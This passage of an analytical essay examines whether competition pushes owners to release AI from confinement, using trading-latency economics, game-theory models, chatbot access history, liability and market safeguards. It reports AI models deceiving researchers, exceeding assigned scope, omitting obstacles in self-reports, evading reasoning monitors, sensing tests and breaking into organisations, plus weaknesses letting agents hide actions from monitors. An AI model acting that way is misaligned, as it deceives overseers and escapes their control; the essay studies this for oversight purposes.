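1,180 ÷ 299,792 = 0.00394 seconds, or 3.94 milliseconds.

Light is slower in glass, where it takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a signal would take 5.8 milliseconds through a perfectly straight optical fibre. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a fibre cable on an unusually direct route, with a delay of about 6.5 milliseconds each way. Microwaves travel through air at almost the full speed of light, and a few years later chains of microwave towers had cut the delay to just over 4 milliseconds.

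Moving from that cable to microwave saved about 2.4 milliseconds, roughly 50 times the median winning margin in London. A firm still using the cable could almost never have won a race that started in Chicago. Microwave links are now within about a tenth of a millisecond of the physical limit, but even that gap is more than twice the median margin.

Firms also pay for *co-location*, placing their computers in the exchange's own data centre. In the early 2010s, a former high-frequency trader wrote in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that a cabinet with enough power for about 23 servers cost $14,000 a month, and that a firm needed space in at least six data centres to compete in New York's share markets. One cabinet in each would have cost about $1 million a year, before computers and links. The New York Stock Exchange gave every customer in its data centre the same length of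 cable, because even an extra metre of fibre adds about five nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

The trader's first system, begun in 2003, had to respond to a price within ten milliseconds. By 2009 the requirement was 250 microseconds, and at one point it fell from 250 to 50 microseconds in six months. To keep up, firms moved work from ordinary software to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure for a specific task. They could also buy a custom chip that read market data and sent orders in 740 nanoseconds.

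Exchanges also sell fast data. *Engineered Simultaneity* reports that the exchanges' direct feeds reach subscribers within tens of microseconds. In 2015 and 2016, the public feed that combines prices from all US stock exchanges took about 1,128 microseconds. It has since become faster, but anyone relying on it then would have been too late for almost every race.

Much of this spending cancels out. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two equally fast firms split $100 million a year in race profits, and a faster link costs $20 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it takes the full $100 million and keeps $80 million after paying for the link, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the profits equally again,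 but each keeps $30 million instead of $50 million. Each firm still does better by buying the link, whatever the other does.

### Fast machines see very little

The former trader wrote that most high-frequency algorithms were fairly simple in concept and succeeded largely because of speed and reliable data. *Cuttlefish*, a 2025 paper about running exchanges on rented cloud computers, similarly reports that fast traders use relatively simple logic and that, in most cases, the exchange's data feed is their only input. Some also use outside data. Traders with complex machine-learning models typically use other connections to the exchange, which are a thousand to ten thousand times slower.

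A fast trading engine has little use for the web, because waiting for a page to load would make it slower than its competitors. It needs a stream of incoming prices and a way to send orders, and a private connection inside the data centre supplies both. The firm's need for speed therefore gives it a reason to block most internet access.

Such an engine might even run inside a sandbox. *Cuttlefish* proposes that traders submit programs in a restricted language to the cloud provider instead of controlling their own machines. The provider would control how fast each program ran and handle all of its communication, to stop a trader from winning merely because its rented computer happened to be running well that day. In tests with 100 traders, the prototype's speed came close to the limits of the cloud hardware. The cloud is slower than the private machines that now win trading races, and the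 design was not meant to contain a hostile AI. But it suggests that strict control over a program's communications need not make the program slow if it reads only one feed and sends orders to only one place.

The engine needs regular updates. The former trader's models lost half their usefulness in three to six months, so researchers had to keep replacing them. That research can use all kinds of data and take days, because it happens before the firm trades with the new models. The firm can keep the engine off the internet while the people and programs that design its next version use the internet freely.

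### Where machine learning fits

Some machine learning is fast enough to run inside a trading engine. *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026) describes a very small neural network that produces an answer in about 25 nanoseconds. Its designers built it for particle detectors, but a trading firm could use the same kind of hardware.

Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, may be fast enough to be useful. *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026) tested two, which took about 30 and 37 microseconds. Judging by the London margins, that delay would lose a firm a large share of its wins, though less than half. Using such a model could still be worthwhile if it was good at recognising the one race in five that loses money.

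Large language models are far slower than this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed fifteen academic trading systems built on them. The most widely used, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

| System | Time per answer | Compared with the median London margin (46 microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Very small neural network on a chip | 25 nanoseconds | About 1,800 times shorter |
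| Small transformer on a chip | 30–37 microseconds | 65% to 81% as long |
| TradingAgents | Over 4 minutes | Over 5 million times longer |

Larger models generally give better answers but take longer to produce them. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) introduced a test called HFTBench to measure this trade-off. A firm could get an answer sooner by using a smaller model and asking it to reason less. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems that use language models, reports that multi-step reasoning is still too slow for decisions in microseconds. It suggests training a small, fast model to imitate a large one, or letting a fast system handle routine decisions and refer difficult ones to a slower model. The trading systems in the survey are research prototypes, so they are weak evidence of what trading firms run in private.

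On this evidence, a language model is much better suited to research, or to forecasts that stay useful for minutes or days, than to the fastest trades. It could read company filings overnight, write and test trading code, or judge how a news story might affect a share's price over the next hour. These tasks benefit from broad data and don't depend on saving a few microseconds.

### A slow adviser and a fast engine

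A trading firm is therefore unlikely to have one AI that reads everything and also wins races measured in microseconds. More plausibly, a broad, slow AI would study the news and decide which shares to trade and how much to risk, and a separate, narrow engine would place the orders. A person could review the AI's advice before it reaches the engine without slowing the engine. If the advice goes stale with a τ of one day, a half-hour review would reduce its value by about 2%.

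The fastest machines in finance run without open internet access, so high-frequency trading is poor evidence that an owner has to give a general AI that access for it to act quickly. An owner may still want to connect an AI to the web to give it broader knowledge, but the profits from trading in microseconds do not measure the value of that knowledge.

The winner-takes-all mechanism carries over to more general systems because a race can happen on any timescale if several parties want something that only one can have. Suppose several firms use language models to read the same company announcement, and the best models typically finish a second apart. If a firm added a classifier that took 50 milliseconds, the delay would rarely change who won, but a reviewer who took 30 seconds would make the firm lose every race. If faster models cut the typical margin to 20 milliseconds, the classifier would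 start to make the firm lose races too. The firm would then have a reason to remove it, even though its delay had not changed.

Many uses of AI involve no race of this kind. Even if the laboratory choosing between two drugs has a rival working on the same disease, an hour spent checking the AI's answer will rarely decide which of them succeeds. Whether developers are right that an AI has to act too quickly for human review therefore depends partly on who they are racing and by how much the winner usually wins.

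Splitting the work between two systems also makes the link between them the most important place for confinement. Isolating the engine limits the broad AI only if something checks what the AI sends to the engine. If the AI can change the engine's code or trading limits without review, it can affect the market within microseconds through the engine, even though the engine has no internet connection.

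## Whether competition makes owners open the box

A check on that link lasts only as long as the firm's owners want it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that most owners would not want such checks for long, mainly because of competition. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI that acts freely serves its owner better than a confined one.
2. The owner's rivals can free their own AIs.
3. An owner who keeps an AI confined while rivals free theirs loses more than the confinement is worth to that owner.
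4. Nobody stops the owners.

If all four are true, owners will open their boxes, even those who would prefer that everyone's box stayed shut.

Looser confinement lets a trading algorithm act sooner and use more kinds of information, which matters because market prices already reflect much of what other traders know. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected similar pressure to loosen control in any broad field with high stakes, opponents and little time to act. They noted that operators of some missile-defence systems already have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An owner whose opponents kept handing control to AIs might have little choice but to do the same.

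In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and his co-writers answer, "They won't." They argue that AIs that can read email and browse the web earn more money, and that a company that constrained its AI too tightly would leave control of the future to a more reckless developer's AI. This is a stronger claim than Sotala and Yampolskiy's, in which a cautious owner loses business to competitors, because here the cautious company suffers a single, total loss. The difference affects whether rivals could hold back together.

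### Two firms

Suppose two trading firms, A and B, each have a boxed AI and earn $10 million a year. Either firm can connect its AI to the live market. Connecting takes $4 million a year from the other firm. It also leads to accidents, which cost the connecting firm an average of $1 million a year and outsiders, such as other investors, an average of $5 million.

| | B keeps its box | B connects |
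|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its box** | A earns 10, B earns 10, outsiders lose nothing | A earns 6, B earns 13, outsiders lose 5 |
| **A connects** | A earns 13, B earns 6, outsiders lose 5 | A earns 9, B earns 9, outsiders lose 10 |

A earns 3 more by connecting, whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B keeps its box, and 9 instead of 6 if B connects. The same is true for B, so both firms connect and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to buy faster links, except that here outsiders suffer most of the harm.

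Now suppose that each firm has to pay for all the harm its AI causes, which averages 6 a year. If A connects, it earns 8 instead of 10 when B keeps its box, and 4 instead of 6 when B has already connected, so both firms now keep their boxes.

In general, if c is the average accident cost that a firm bears itself, connecting changes its profit by

4 − c

The firm connects if c is below 4 and keeps its box if c is above 4. If it has to pay a share s of outsiders' losses, then c = 1 + 5s, which exceeds 4 when s is above 60%. A law could therefore make the firm keep its box without making it pay for all of those losses, but if the firm had to pay for only half, c would be 3.5 and it would still connect.

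Real firms also compete year after year, which gives them a possible way out. Suppose each firm keeps its box as long as the other does, and connects permanently if the other connects. A firm that breaks this arrangement earns 13 for one year and 9 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. If it values next year's profit at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's, keeping the box pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 9δ/(1 − δ)

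which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/4. Most established firms value next year's profit at well over three-quarters of this year's, so two of them could keep their boxes without any law.

The arrangement depends on each firm being able to see whether the other has connected. It is harder to maintain among ten firms than between two, and competition law may forbid rivals from openly agreeing not to improve their products. If the firms believe that a year's lead would decide the market permanently, as Yudkowsky and his co-writers fear with superintelligence, they have no future gains to protect by holding back, and the arrangement collapses.

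### Whether a freer AI earns more

In the example, connecting only moves money from one firm to the other, but a freer AI might also do more useful work. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen's "tool" AI only classifies or predicts, and people carry out any action. An agent has an economic advantage because nobody has to approve and perform each step. Branwen argued that an agent also learns and reasons better, because both involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to run a program or search a database. Owners of tool AIs will therefore be under pressure to turn them into agents.

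Branwen makes a good case that owners will want agents, but a weaker one that they will want unconfined agents. The trading firm's forecaster would probably do better if it could retrieve a company's accounts when the share price looked odd, instead of receiving the same file every evening. But it could retrieve accounts that the firm had already stored inside the box, and choose how to use its computing time, without being able to contact anyone.

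In its May 2026 account of containing Claude, Anthropic said that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May that level of access was routine, and Anthropic said its developers were more productive for it. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, Anthropic wrote, the loss from not deploying them tips the balance heavily towards adoption, "as long as products can be made safe". Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also took the risk with its own systems. The passage supports the first premise, though it doesn't mention competitors, and the loss it describes is the work that would otherwise go undone.

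This matters for the two firms. Suppose connecting also creates new business worth v to the firm that does it. Its profit then changes by

4 + v − c

If v is 3 and c is 1, both firms connect and earn 12 each, up from the 10 they earned with boxes, so they no longer have a reason to want an agreement. A monopolist would connect too, gaining 3 and losing 1, so competition isn't needed to explain why firms connect. Making each firm bear the full harm of 6 doesn't solve the problem either. Each would still gain 1 by connecting, because it takes 4 from its rival, even though the connection creates 3 of new value and causes 6 of harm.

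### How chatbots went online

Commercial chatbots are the best-documented case of companies giving their AIs more access. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it could answer only from its training data, which ended in 2021. Within three years it could operate a web browser for its users.

| Date | What the company did |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT without web access |
| February 2023 | Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that searched the web |
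| March 2023 | OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse, run code and use other companies' services |
| July 2023 | OpenAI turned browsing off because it sometimes showed users text that publishers charged for |
| September 2023 | OpenAI turned browsing back on |
| October 2024 | Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer; OpenAI added a new search feature to ChatGPT |
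| January 2025 | OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could carry out tasks on websites |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added web search to the Claude chatbot |
| July 2025 | OpenAI combined browsing, research and running code in ChatGPT agent |

OpenAI has continued in this direction. Its November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists better computer use among the models' selling points.

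The dates fit the competitive argument but do not prove it. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a model that searched the web, in 2021, so it knew how to do this before it released ChatGPT. It announced browsing for ChatGPT six weeks after Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". But users wanted current answers, and a company with no rivals would probably have provided them eventually, so competition may have affected when OpenAI added browsing more than whether it did. ChatGPT was also not in a box in the strict sense, since OpenAI had not promised to keep it offline for safety.

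Twice in 2023, companies tightened a restriction and then relaxed it. After the Bing chatbot produced some disturbing conversations in February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation, but began raising the limit within a week. OpenAI suspended browsing for about twelve weeks. Browsing had a clear outside victim, the publishers, who could complain and sue.

Claude is evidence against the claim that a company will lose to competitors if it keeps its chatbot offline. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and did not add web search to its chatbot for two years. Anthropic says its revenue still grew about tenfold during 2024. But much of that revenue came from businesses that built Claude into their own software and could connect it to a search engine themselves. A developer that keeps its own chatbot offline but sells the model to others lets its customers decide whether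 to connect it to live data. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't control what people later connect it to.

### Isolation that customers pay for

Some customers will pay extra for a closed box. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection, after 18 months of work. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. Google now sells a version of Gemini that runs on disconnected machines in a customer's own building, partly for governments with secret data.

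These buyers have different incentives from the trading firm. An intelligence agency could not put its most secret files into a chatbot on the public internet, so isolation makes the AI more useful for this work. At a conference in 2024, a CIA official described a race to apply generative AI to intelligence data and said she wanted the United States to win it. An air gap allowed the agencies to compete in that race, so competition can even favour the box.

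The agency keeps its box closed because a leak would harm the agency itself. In terms of the two firms, its c is far above 4. But its aim is to protect secrets, and it confines the AI only incidentally. The agency will make the box strong enough to keep its files from foreign spies, but inside the classified network it may let the AI read from and write to any number of computers, and officers may act on whatever the AI tells them. Demand from governments also doesn't suggest that an ordinary company would pay for the same isolation. A shop that wants an AI to answer customers' emails has fewer secrets and needs the connection.

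### Models that companies held back

The competitive argument would be in doubt if developers often gave up profitable releases because they were dangerous. Developers did so more than once in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it judged the potential damage too great for a general release. But it treated the restriction as a delay, saying it expected a broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards improved. Limiting who can use a model also doesn't box it, because the permitted users can still give it access to real systems.

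OpenAI slowed its work in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI gave the details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures.

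OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that its monitoring now used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Competition had not prevented the company from accepting the expense and delays. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued, so OpenAI delayed future products while still selling current ones. The pause also came after an accident, when OpenAI was dealing with a problem it could previously have treated as hypothetical.

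In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing or deploying any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, but left that judgement to itself. It soon acted on the promise, pausing training again on 20 September, for 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

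*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the cancellation. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly in public, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

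This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model despite strong competition, but it is not a pure test of the argument. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and its buyers would have suffered some of the damage, so even a company with no concern for outsiders might have held it back. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell.

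### After the October restart

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it built an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. This is some evidence that a more capable AI doesn't always need a more open box, and that people can want an agent without wanting an unconfined one.

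Removing the obvious connection was not enough to close the box. OpenAI had kept a few services for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents OpenAI had set to attack its own defences found weaknesses in almost all of these services, each giving limited internet access. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened the network rules. It plans to keep live access closed until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said which safeguards would be enough.

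GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November, less than two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers and notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Both companies had previously said it would make sense to pace development.

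The two-month delay may have produced a safer model. OpenAI said in the system card, its published safety report, that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points to less reassuring results. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as intended. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI also rated its hacking ability "Critical", the highest risk category.

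OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated poorly about its work. Strikingly, its replacement, GPT-6.2, did worse than GPT-6 on a measure of such communication. But OpenAI did not compare GPT-6.2 with the cancelled GPT-6.1, so it could still be a large improvement on that model. The results suggest that OpenAI required GPT-6.2, which was more capable than GPT-6, to behave roughly as well as that model, which was already on sale.

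OpenAI set out its general approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As employees and then the public start using the model, OpenAI gives it more access and relies more on its alignment and on other controls. The model has to pass a safety review before each stage. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

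The box is therefore tightest before the model has customers. OpenAI's reasons can explain this, since the company has more evidence about a model by the time it goes on sale. Competition could also explain it, because customers pay for what an agent can reach on their computers and never see the conditions in which it trained. A better test would be a company that kept a successful product disconnected for years while its rivals sold connected ones. The closest example is Claude, which went two years without web search before getting it.

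### Openings without a competitor

Competition is only one reason to let an AI out. Sotala's 2018 *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists five routes to voluntary release: economic or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, desperation, moral belief, and confidence that the AI is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities or has good values. Sotala's earlier survey with Yampolskiy also mentioned desperation and moral belief.

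Growing confidence is the route to release most like ordinary business. A company follows it by giving a model more access after each safety review, which is dangerous if the model can tell when it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In the two-firm example, an overconfident owner believes that c is close to zero. A higher penalty for accidents does little to deter an owner who does not expect one.

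Sotala also described an AI that stays confined but is effectively in control. It only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy had earlier given the medical example of APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. They wrote that as doctors came to trust such a system, following its recommendations might become standard practice and challenging it might become difficult. They also pointed out that following a machine's advice is a good way to avoid blame.

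The trading firm's staff could end up in the same position. Traders who lose money can point to the forecast if they followed it, but have to explain their decision if they overrode it. After a few good years, the staff might approve every recommendation. The firm would still have its air gap and human gate, and its managers would never have decided to open the box.

### Making the owner pay

In the example of the two firms, raising c above 4 would deter owners who respond to profit. Liability is the most direct way to do this, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose the average costs in the example come from a 1% chance each year of one large accident, which would cost the firm 100 and outsiders 500. If a court makes the firm pay everything, its expected cost is 6. If the whole firm is worth only 300, it can lose at most 300, so its expected cost is 3 and it connects anyway. Liability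 would deter the firm only if it had at least 400 to lose. A small trading firm with a powerful AI is therefore harder to deter than a large bank.

Victims also have to find out who harmed them. Hugging Face didn't know at first, and neither did two of the organisations that Claude models broke into. If victims identify the firm only half the time, the 500 in harm to outsiders adds an average of 2.5 to the firm's costs instead of 5. Its c is then 3.5, just too low for the firm to keep the box closed.

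Liability may also lead firms to connect their AIs more safely instead of keeping them boxed. Suppose a firm can connect its AI with safeguards that cost 2 a year and prevent four-fifths of the harm. If it has to pay for all the harm, the remaining accidents cost it 1.2. It takes 4 from its rival and spends 3.2, so it gains 0.8, whereas it would lose 2 without safeguards. Outsiders are also much safer than they would be without liability. This resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic say they are doing. But if both firms connect with safeguards, their gains cancel out and each earns 6.8, less than the 10 each would earn if both kept their AIs boxed.

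Compulsory insurance would help with small firms, because the insurer could pay for harm that the firm can't. The firm would pay a premium in advance, so even an unlikely future disaster would cost it money now, and the insurer could offer a discount for stricter confinement. But premiums would be hard to set. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims, but they have little experience of harm by AI agents. A fault in one widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. In 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but victims may still receive nothing.

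Reputational damage can raise c without a court's involvement. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each message gives a potential customer a reason to hesitate. So far the damage does not seem to have been ruinous. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reported, although it had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year. Reputational damage also depends on people hearing about accidents, so a company that reports its own suffers more than one that hides them.

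Regulation, by contrast, can bind both firms at once. If a rule forbids connecting, A and B each earn 10 instead of 9, and neither loses business to the other. In the original example both should welcome the rule, although each could earn 13 by secretly breaking it. If an inspector has a 10% chance of catching a firm that cheats, the fine must exceed 30, or three years' profit, to outweigh the extra 3. But if connecting also creates new business worth 3, both firms earn more without the rule and will probably lobby against it.

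Inspection is difficult even when the company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. An inspector enforcing a rule against connecting would have to find such weaknesses at companies that had not agreed to a review.

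A rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If it binds only A, then B connects and earns 13 while A earns 6, and A has a strong reason to move abroad or get the rule repealed. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the sociologist James Hughes, who argued that outlawing a technology merely moves it to other countries. This is a serious problem for rules about training AI models, which a company can do in many places, but less so where all competitors have to use the same local service. For example, trading firms from any country have to send their orders through the exchange where a share trades, so the exchange and its regulator can impose the same check on all of them.

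## How trading firms and regulators limit fast machines

US regulators have required automatic checks on orders to stock exchanges since 2011, and exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. The best evidence of how such limits work and fail comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed for a few minutes, and a software fault that nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. In both cases, the programs sent orders they had permission to send and the exchanges accepted them, so neither accident involved a program escaping.

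### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the event and was written by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, the main S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago, had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

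At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When it had sold the same number earlier, partly by hand, the job had taken more than five hours. This time it took 20 minutes:

1. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began to sell.
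2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, these firms made over a third of all trades, nearly 140,000 contracts, and sold about 2,000 of those they had built up. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. The price fell by 3% in four minutes.
3. By 2:45 there were few other buyers left. In about 15 seconds, the fast firms traded 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7%.
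4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The program's rule was based on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast firms then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy.

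Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said that the pause followed a drop of 12.75 index points in about half a second. The pause did not stop the original seller, a fund whose program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. It seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, though nobody can know what the market would have done without it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. It recommended using short pauses more often, each followed by an auction to restart trading. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

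Pauses had a worse effect on individual shares. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop when prices moved too far, so staff could find out what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but so many stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers. A few orders then matched placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, the existing market-wide halts were never triggered.

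In 2015 US authorities also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related charges the following year. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

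The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated it for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, reusing a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on.

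Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer orders it had already completed. The system made over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code on those servers too.

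Knight had checks earlier in the process, but too few at the point where orders left the firm. For example, it did not compare outgoing orders with incoming customer orders. An internal account for trades that Knight could not match to an order had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. A monitoring screen showed the growing position but not the limit, so staff had to already know the limit.

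Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If the positions built up steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading within the first second.

The SEC's rule requiring such controls had been in effect for over a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had not considered what would happen if the order-sending program failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, and it had fixed only the specific causes of that mistake.

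The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, under 3% of its trading loss, in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had merged with another firm within a year of the loss. In the earlier example of two competing firms, an owner keeps its box closed if it bears enough of the cost of accidents. Knight bore an enormous cost, but it had not noticed that its limits did not work.

### Checks before an order leaves

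Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's own checks. Brokers allowed this practice, which traders called "naked access", because customers wanted to save time. In 2009 the research firm Aite Group estimated that it accounted for 38% of US share trading.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended the practice of sending customers' orders to an exchange unchecked. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires *pre-trade checks*, automatic tests of each order before it reaches the exchange. A broker must block orders that look mistaken or that would put the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't switch them off. This separation is weaker when a broker trades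 with its own money, because the same firm then runs both the trading program and the checks.

The European Union's equivalent rules, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018 and cover testing in more detail. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market and have a designated person approve it before use. It must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. New algorithms start under preset limits, such as caps on order size and the number of exchanges they use. A kill function must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders.

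RTS 6 also requires people to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million in new positions every five seconds. A person can limit a long accident, but only an automatic check could have prevented the first few million dollars of exposure. A kill function would still have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought.

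Reliable figures for the delay a pre-trade check adds are hard to find. Vendors of specialised hardware advertise checks that take well under a microsecond, but they have an interest in making the delay sound short. Based on the London margins, a firm whose rivals had no check would lose only 1–2% of its races because of even a full microsecond's delay, and the rules require rivals to have a check too.

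Neither rule fixes how long a check should take. Firms therefore compete to run their checks faster, and a firm that checks thoroughly still loses races if its rivals run only a basic check. A panel of trading engineers described a similar choice in A-Team Insight's *Is Speed No Longer the Hard Part in Trading Infrastructure?*, published in 2026. In an exchange's data centre, they strip a trading computer down to fixed addresses and a single communications protocol, which leaves less to attack without slowing the machine. But they avoid running security monitoring software on the same computer because it would slow trading down. One panellist said it used 11–21% of the processor.

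### Halting the whole market

After the Flash Crash, US regulators first tried pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this with price bands, which block trades at extreme prices. The exchanges also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market.

| Limit | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
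| Price band for one share | An order would trade outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies | The exchange blocks the trade |
| Pause for one share | The best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, from the previous day's close | Share trading stops for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day |
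| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Share trading stops for the rest of the day |

Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. No firm could gain by keeping its machines running while the exchanges were closed, so firms had no competitive reason to evade the halts.

Halts can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. When some of the shares inside a fund had stopped trading, traders could not tell what the fund was worth, and some funds briefly sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

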